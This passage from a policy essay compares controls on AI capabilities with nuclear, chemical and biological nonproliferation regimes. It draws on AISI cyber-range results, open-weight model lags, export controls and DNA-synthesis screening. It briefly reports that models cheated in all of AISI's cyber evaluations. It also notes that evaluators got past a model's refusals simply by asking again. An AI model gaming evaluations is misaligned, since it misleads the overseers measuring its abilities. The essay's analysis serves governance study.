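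AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, eight months earlier no model had beaten the small and weakly defended network.

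Open-weight models made some of the same progress a few months later. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published its weights. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public test with 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and its fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can, with partial credit for milestones. The table combines the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with earlier ones from the two institutes.

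| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts (May version) |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | Completed |
| Kimi K3 | Open since July | 32% | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts; step 17 on average |
| GLM-5.2 | Open since June | 21% or 24%, in two tests | Step 11 on average |

An open-weight model completed The Last Ones about three months after the first closed model, though much less reliably. The difference on ExploitBench is larger than the scores suggest. Kimi K3 never reached the final milestone, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

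That difference did not last long. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but outside evidence supports their finding. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

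Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5, which it equalled, completed AISI's hardest range. If a lag of four to seven months also applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open-weight model of similar cyber ability would arrive between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a few models, and AISI cautioned in July that open developers might not repeat the largest recent jumps on the same schedule.

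### Where the benchmark gap misleads

The real gap may be wider than public benchmarks suggest, because developers can tune a model to tests they can see. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering test. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, they scored 42% and 80%. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones.

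Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so comparing only released models understates their lead. AISI notes, for example, that Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model. Dangerous skills may also spread more slowly than others. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did much worse on exploits than expected from its general ability. But GLM-5.3's exploits a month later make it hard to count on that weakness as a lasting barrier.

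The gap in usable ability may be narrower. AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with some or all safeguards switched off, but a criminal using the public version would have to get past those safeguards. The open models offered little resistance, and AISI got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. A determined attacker might also get more out of the open models than AISI, which made no special effort to bring out their full ability. Low prices help attackers by making repeated attempts affordable. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Against a real company, though, failed attempts might set off an alarm.

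Most cyber ranges lack alarms, so a high score on them shows what a model can do to an unmonitored network. Sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 roughly equalled Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its release, as Epoch AI noted in a June review. This is some evidence that benchmark scores overstate the harm a release will cause, but GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, so its record is weak evidence about an equally capable model without them.

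The tests have flaws. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and also found that letting a model use more computing power on a task changes both its measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. These results don't transfer to biology, so we can't infer from a six-month lag in cyber ability how soon an open-weight model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Counting the developers

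Training compute is one way to estimate how many organisations can build capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the 10^26 threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023, though it calls this estimate speculative. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have very probably passed 10^26 as well, but they don't publish the figures, and Epoch AI has no estimate for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. The models it estimates were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP include some from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the United States, Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 such models.

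Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. There were 30 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, so reaching the low end of that forecast requires fewer than two new models a month, and reaching the high end requires six to seven. It is too early to tell which end will be closer to the actual count. They also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that the number of new models above this threshold would stay at about 14 to 16 a year. This fits Toner's distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets.

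Training compute is a poor way to count the developers who can reach a fixed capability, because several of the strongest open-weight models of their time were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what GPT-4 took, yet all three score far above it. A regulator who tracked only training runs larger than the original GPT-4's would have missed them.

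In its June 2026 report *Red Lines*, CNAS counted at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. CAISI had already noted in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. The most prominent are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Outside China, Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. OpenAI and Google have also published weights, but for models well behind their best.

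Some of these organisations are not especially large. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, although it raised more from investors when it listed its shares in January 2026. Eight months after the listing, its model was building complete exploits.

The number of open releases need not rise with the number of capable developers. Meta, whose LLaMA weights spread widely in 2023, offered its Muse Spark model only through an API in April 2026, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. A developer that has spent heavily on a model may prefer to sell access to it. But restricting a fixed capability works only if every developer that reaches it holds back. In early April, only Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones. By late July, at least four publicly released closed models and one that anyone could download could also complete it.

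## Nuclear controls and their few suppliers

More than eighty years after the first atomic bombs, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* drew on this record when it proposed similar controls for AI. Nuclear controls had the advantage that the ingredients of a bomb are hard to make and that, for decades, few countries could sell the equipment for making them.

### The hard step

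A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing it the most difficult step in building a weapon. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. Plutonium forms in a reactor as uranium fuel is used, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

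Early uranium enrichment plants were enormous. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, on the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant employed about 12,000 people at its peak and enclosed 44 acres under one roof. By 1945 it was using nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

A plant like that is hard to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large buildings, while a team can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore concentrated on the fissile material.

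### The treaty, the inspectors and the export lists

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear energy. They also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting civilian material to weapons.

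Much of this checking is bookkeeping. Each plant reports how much nuclear material it had at the start of a period, how much came in and went out, and how much is left. Inspectors compare these figures with operating records and their own measurements, and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The method works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well for plants that process material in bulk. If a reprocessing plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the error could be as large as 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so errors of that size are a reason to limit the number of such plants as well as inspect them.

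*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* stresses that the treaty and the agency can detect violations but can't enforce the rules. The agency's board can refer a country to the UN Security Council. In September 2026 it voted to refer Iran, for the first time in 20 years, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). In November Iran's Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, urged the authorities to consider leaving the treaty, as Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *Iran's Assembly of Experts Calls for Review of Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Members may leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

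India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) describes how it bought nuclear technology from abroad. Canada supplied a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it. An American firm helped design India's reprocessing plant, apparently without needing a US government licence. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from this equipment.

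The United States and the Soviet Union responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. Its members agree which equipment and materials to control and on what conditions, and each government writes the rules into its own export policy. Under the first guidelines, from January 1976, members were to refrain from selling enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and the IAEA had to inspect any plant sold anyway. In 1991 coalition forces discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq that the IAEA had largely missed. The group then banned sales of such plants, with rare exceptions for countries that already had the technology, and required new buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The IAEA also gained broader inspection rights through an Additional Protocol, but only in countries that agreed to it.

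### Few sellers and two superpowers

By the mid-1970s about a dozen countries were selling nuclear technology of some kind. France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. Brazil sought the complete fuel cycle from several suppliers, including West Germany. Gheorghe argues that more sellers make restraint harder, because a buyer can play them off against one another and a strict seller loses the contract. A buyer who wants four suppliers to bid against each other has five possible combinations if there are five suppliers, and 210 if there are ten.

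India did this skilfully. In July 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay, the head of India's nuclear programme accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then told the Americans about the benefits the Soviet Union could provide. Each superpower wanted the contract, partly because it feared the other would do too little to stop India from building a bomb.

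South Korea later tried to buy the technology for a bomb, as the suppliers were starting to coordinate. It became interested in nuclear weapons in 1969, when President Nixon announced that America's allies should do more for their own defence. It approached France for a reprocessing plant and Canada for reactors that would produce suitable plutonium. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold the reactors. The United States also threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea and cut off funding for reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and ended the effort by 1981. The United States had to win over only two sellers. If ten had been willing to sell, it would have had to win over all of them, because South Korea needed only one reprocessing plant.

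Sellers within the group still competed. In 1978, Romania bought shielded chambers for extracting plutonium. It chose a French firm over its American rival because the French firm offered a much lower price and less intrusive inspections.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains why the rival superpowers cooperated on the nonproliferation treaty by combining two common explanations of it. In one, the treaty is a bargain that most countries accept voluntarily, because they would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than one with many. In the other, it is a cartel that the superpowers impose. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the treaty needs both voluntary compliance and coercion. A few countries want the bomb whatever others do, so someone has to coerce them, but this is feasible only because most countries comply without coercion. The superpowers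 have to collude so that they share the burden and neither restrains its own allies while the other lets its allies arm. In Sytsma's framework for AI, a control similarly fails when too many actors have to be restrained at once.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the superpowers' cooperation to the trouble that newly nuclear allies had caused them, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in a collection of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. He thinks cooperation began because the Soviet Union had become able to strike the United States, which made both sides want to stabilise Europe. In his view, the Soviets worried chiefly about a nuclear West Germany. The motive matters to anyone hoping to repeat the arrangement, because on Nuti's account the superpowers had to feel vulnerable to each other before they would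 cooperate.

### Centrifuges and the Khan network

The gas centrifuge made enrichment much easier to copy and hide. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and a series of machines raises the share of uranium-235 a little at each step. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, worked on the design in the Soviet Union until 1956 and remembered how the machines worked, which an export list could not prevent. At a conference the following year he realised how advanced his Soviet team's machines were, and he then patented the technology, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

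Centrifuge technology later spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took designs home in the 1970s and later ran the network that supplied the other three countries. Pakistani officials blame rogue individuals for the sales to Iran and North Korea. Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this, because Pakistan's government was interested in exporting centrifuges.

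Kemp argues that a country could build centrifuges without a supplier like Khan. By the 1960s, he writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. For *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, he told MIT News in *3 Questions*. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, which many developing countries could now match.

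Kemp concludes that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, while suppliers were tightening their rules. Controls may still hold back a government that manages research badly, as in Libya and possibly Iraq, but they can do little more than delay a competent one. Most of the countries that mastered centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp therefore wants policy to address why governments want nuclear weapons, by reducing threats to their security and making the weapons a source of shame instead of status.

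Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, finds the study persuasive enough to merit wide debate, but reads it as a case for reducing policy's over-dependence on supply controls. Gheorghe gives supply more weight. Iran and North Korea both relied on Pakistani technology, and few other buyers dared to deal with a seller outside the suppliers' group. Fuhrmann, in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were statistically more likely to acquire the bomb. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a government that wants a bomb has more reason to seek assistance.

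Kemp and his critics are partly describing different countries. Italy and Sweden had the engineers but no pressing need for a bomb. Pakistan, Libya, Iran and North Korea had stronger motives, and all four used foreign designs. Kemp's sample also omits any country that never started a centrifuge programme because the controls made it look too difficult. His evidence shows that a capable government can get around supply controls, but leaves open whether they hinder a less capable one.

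Newer technologies may make plants smaller or easier to build. In 2009 GE Hitachi applied for an American licence for a commercial plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* describes the potential profits as considerable but the benefits to consumers as much smaller. Allison and Herzog worry about 3D-printed centrifuge parts and AI models that could replace some of the experts a weapons programme needs. They add that commercial technology improves steadily, while inspectors have tended to get better tools and powers only after a crisis such as the discovery in Iraq.

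### How much the controls achieved

Ten countries had acquired nuclear weapons by 2014, and South Africa later gave its weapons up. Gheorghe's count, which treats India as a nuclear power from its 1974 test, shows a marked slowdown:

| Period | Countries that acquired the bomb | Control over suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | 7 | Weak, with intense superpower rivalry |
| 1975–1990 | 2 | Suppliers Group, backed by both superpowers |
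| 1991–2014 | 1 | Suppliers Group, tightened under American pressure |

By 2014, twenty-four countries had sought a nuclear bomb or the ability to build one quickly. Counts that also include governments that only explored the idea exceed 30. During the treaty negotiations of the 1960s, delegates expected many more nuclear powers than there are now, and some analysts predicted 25 or more.

The timing fits Gheorghe's argument that supplier control made the difference, but the NPT had also just come into force, and relations between the superpowers had improved. Gheorghe's cases are mixed too. American threats to South Korea went well beyond the two disputed sales, and Romania abandoned its ambitions after a revolution overthrew the dictator who held them.

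The historian Francis Gavin divides American nonproliferation methods into legal agreements, coercion and assurances to allies. South Korea became interested in a bomb when the American commitment appeared to weaken, which shows why assurances matter. Hal Brands, one of the reviewers who discuss Gavin's work in Maddux's collection, asks how much of the restraint in South Korea and West Germany came from the promise of protection and how much from the American troops stationed there. The two effects are hard to separate because both countries had the promise and the troops.

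The United States also relaxed its policy when something else seemed more important. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being", and Pakistan later got the bomb.

Kemp gives some credit to norms and trade. A country with strong economic ties to the United States has much to lose by building a weapon it doesn't urgently need. This probably explains Sweden better than it explains North Korea, which had few such ties. Most countries needed little persuading, which left the superpowers free to concentrate on a few. Supply controls slowed some of those few and gave diplomats time to work on them, but there is no good way to estimate how many bombs each method prevented.

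Several authors expect the system to weaken. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that great-power competition is eroding the cooperation that sustained the system. Gibbons (2021) points out that agreement gets harder when three, four or five powers must act together. By then the five recognised nuclear powers had been meeting regularly for 11 years but had done little to repair the treaty's weaknesses. Gheorghe predicted in 2019 that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia would sharply increase proliferation. The number of nuclear powers was still nine in 2025, so the increase has been slower to come than Gheorghe's theory implies.

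### Uranium and model weights

Toner imagined a bomb that needed less and less uranium, but added that real nuclear technology, unlike AI, has fortunately not developed that way. The centrifuge makes this contrast less sharp, because it made enrichment plants small and cheap enough to hide, much as in the thought experiment. But the bomb still needed its uranium, so inspectors who might miss a plant could still track the material going into it.

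A file of model weights contains nothing comparable to fissile material. A country that wants ten bombs needs roughly ten times as much fissile material as it needs for one, and selling some reduces its own stock. Copying a weight file leaves the original intact, costs almost nothing and gives off no emissions. Supporters of AI controls can reply that chips, unlike weights, are physical objects, which is why proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA tend to start with chips.

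Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), accept that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, though enforcement still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the core techniques are widely known and rival countries can match the best models within months. Governments that tried to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then API access, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo these restrictions, and a society that had relied on them would be badly prepared.

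Encryption software is a closer match for a weight file, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the United States tried to control it in the 1990s. The government restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The precedent shows how hard it is to contain something people can copy. It is weaker evidence on whether the attempt is worthwhile, because encryption mainly protects people, while a model that builds exploits can do serious damage.

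API access also resembles nuclear deals in which the supplier keeps the sensitive part. In December 1967 the Soviet Union offered Romania a reactor on condition that it used Soviet fuel and returned the spent fuel, which would have kept Romania from getting the plutonium. Romania also had Western sellers available, and it eventually bought Canadian reactors, which produce more plutonium. Since 2010 Russia has offered to build, own and run power stations abroad, supplying the customer with electricity and handling the fuel and waste itself. A buyer who wants the plutonium will accept such terms only if nobody else will sell the equipment outright. A company that vets its API users faces the same problem once people can download a comparable model for free.

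## Chemical and biological controls among many suppliers

Nuclear controls could concentrate on one rare material and a dozen or so sellers. Chemical weapons are made from substances that also go into plastics, pesticides and medicines, and thousands of factories make or use these substances. Biological weapons are made from microbes or toxins, many of which occur in nature. Both fields have many possible suppliers, and in this respect they resemble AI more closely than the nuclear trade does.

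### Declaring and inspecting chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, holding or using chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members outside it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that members comply.

The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous and how commercially useful they are. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. A member may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics. Members must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of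 a Schedule 3 chemical a year, and the thresholds for more dangerous chemicals are much lower.

Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to routine inspection, and before the Covid pandemic the OPCW carried out about 240 inspections a year. If it chose sites at random, it would inspect each one about once every twenty years, so it visits the riskier plants more often. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the host is not allowed to refuse. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accusation that inspectors failed to confirm would embarrass the accuser.

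The convention's clearest success is the destruction of old stockpiles. Eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia held about 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. But inspectors could only supervise the destruction of what governments declared. In 2018, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Members did not add Novichoks to the convention's schedules until 2019.

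A separate, informal arrangement covers exports. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and got much of what it needed to make them from Western companies. In response, Australia brought together a group of exporting countries in 1985, which became known as the Australia Group. Its members are now 42 countries and the European Union. They keep common lists of chemicals, equipment, pathogens and toxins that need an export licence. A member that refuses a licence tells the others, who are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This rule is meant to prevent the undercutting that Gheorghe described among nuclear suppliers.

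The lists are not legally binding, and China, the world's largest chemical producer, is not a member. A determined trader inside a member country can also get around them. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, kept supplying Iraq with ingredients for mustard gas until 1988, and the weapons killed people. A Dutch court did not convict him of complicity in war crimes until 2005.

### Aum Shinrikyo and Syria

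Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious movement that included trained chemists, released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 22 people, counting later deaths, and injured thousands. The group had bought the ingredients in Japan through companies it controlled. Export licences could not stop these purchases because nothing crossed a border, and each purchase looked like ordinary business. Japan also had no law against making sarin.

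Lack of skill limited the damage more than lack of supplies did. Aum built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked as planned, and the sarin the group used in Tokyo was impure. Its attempts at biological weapons failed altogether. Police had found traces of sarin near Aum's main compound months before the Tokyo attack, but they acted too slowly and were still preparing a raid when the attack happened.

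UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, now obliges every state to outlaw the spread of such weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. Such a law would have let the Japanese police act on the sarin itself, but it would not have made the ingredients harder to buy. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that governments should confirm that the resolution's duty extends to the risks from AI.

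The Syrian government obtained ingredients for its chemical weapons programme abroad, and Britain acknowledged in 2014 that British companies had probably supplied some of them in the 1980s. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under threat of American air strikes and with Russian encouragement, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell, the OPCW estimated in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme, several times the number Syria had declared.

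Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which is not on any schedule because it is needed worldwide to treat water, so no export list can keep it from a government. The controls raised the cost of Syria's programme and removed most of its stock, but they depended on the threat of force and worked only on what Syria chose to declare. Aum's case shows a different weakness, which is that a private buyer with a plausible company could pass as an ordinary customer.

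### Biological weapons and licensed laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections on its territory during the treaty negotiations, then ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Members later spent six years negotiating a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

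This objection has a technical basis. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a small sample can quickly become a large stock, so a figure like the nuclear inspectors' "material unaccounted for" would mean little. Biological laboratories also lack the large, distinctive sites that make other kinds of arms control easier, according to Brookings.

Some countries therefore license the people who work with dangerous microbes. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacists, obtained plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection by claiming to represent a laboratory that did not exist. Possessing the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress then ordered rules on transfers of dangerous microbes, and extended the rules to possession after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Under the resulting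 select agent rules, the FBI assesses the security risk of people who seek access. Laboratories handling the most dangerous agents must also assess whether their staff remain suitable.

Licensing is practical here because only about 230 American organisations need to register, and they are easier to identify than everyone who might want a microbe. But a licence cannot guarantee that its holder is trustworthy. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone was not conclusive.

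In January 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a description of how they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered from a company for about $100,000. Horsepox is not known to harm people, and the team wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. But the world controls smallpox mainly by keeping the known samples in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and guarding them is no longer enough if a laboratory can build a poxvirus from a published sequence. According to US government guidance in the Federal Register (2023), someone who wants to do harm with a pathogen of any kind no longer needs access to a natural sample.

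Critics thought the vaccine did not justify showing others how to make a poxvirus from purchased DNA. Evans replied that anyone familiar with the field could already see that it was possible. His team had long experience with poxviruses, so its success does not mean a novice could do the same. The work shifted attention from the freezers where samples are kept to the companies that sell DNA.

### Who checks DNA orders

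A DNA supplier's software compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", which come from dangerous organisms or help to make them dangerous, and staff review the matches. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds growing agreement that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, and ask for evidence of a legitimate purpose when an order contains a sequence of concern.

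DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. In 2009, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that the consortium now represents most of the world's capacity to make genes.

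Screening can cover most DNA synthesis capacity without covering most suppliers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Others may screen without advertising it. The number of suppliers depends on the product. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening, counts about 200 firms that make gene-length DNA. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. Up to five times as many firms make short pieces, which are harder to screen because each carries less information.

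Sequence checks cost little because free software exists. Customer checks have cost more because staff must look into each buyer's employer and publications. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, with accuracy at least as good. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so this would reduce the cost of the check from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%. A supplier still gains little by paying for checks that its rivals skip, because the benefit goes to the public. Many suppliers therefore want governments to require all suppliers to screen.

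### When some suppliers do not check

Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. IFP says that experts disputed the method, but that unpublished studies support the broader finding that current screening would not stop a determined buyer. The problem is therefore both poor checking by consortium members and the absence of checks elsewhere.

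Many people assume that a single supplier that doesn't screen makes everyone else's screening useless. IFP disagrees, because a buyer may not know which supplier that is, and a failed attempt can lead to an investigation. In a simple version of this argument, a buyer chooses suppliers at random. A fraction c of them screen, and each of those catches a dangerous order with probability d. The chance that an order is caught is a = cd. If half the buyers who are caught stop, through arrest or fear, and the rest try again, the chance that a buyer eventually succeeds is

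(1 − a) / (1 − a/2)

With d at 90%, the buyer succeeds 90% of the time if a fifth of suppliers screen, 71% if half do, and 44% if four-fifths do. Each additional supplier that screens helps more than the last. In IFP's own, more detailed model, patchy screening also achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers take part. IFP sets a target of 80% by 2030.

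The result depends on the buyer not knowing which suppliers screen. If he can identify one that doesn't, he succeeds whatever the others do. IFP therefore opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, even though such lists would help responsible firms win customers.

IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker that sharply reduced car theft in American cities although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison overstates what screening can do. If 2% of cars have trackers, a thief who steals fifty cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one with a tracker. Someone who wants a pathogen may need to succeed only once, and that one success could do far more harm than any car theft. Partial screening reduces the risk, but a society that can't tolerate a single failure also needs other defences.

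### American, British and European rules in late 2026

In the United States, a White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires everyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences to buy DNA from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software and try to get dangerous orders past suppliers. The 2024 rules that the policy replaces had let suppliers vouch for their own compliance. An institution that breaks the new rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

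Private buyers remain free to use any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. *New US Rules on Synthetic DNA* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's reporting, describes two other objections. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about buyers ordering short pieces from several suppliers, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly.

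The policy may also reduce the uncertainty that IFP's argument relies on. Researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and a would-be attacker could use the same information to find uncertified ones. Some uncertified suppliers will still screen, so the attacker could not be sure of success.

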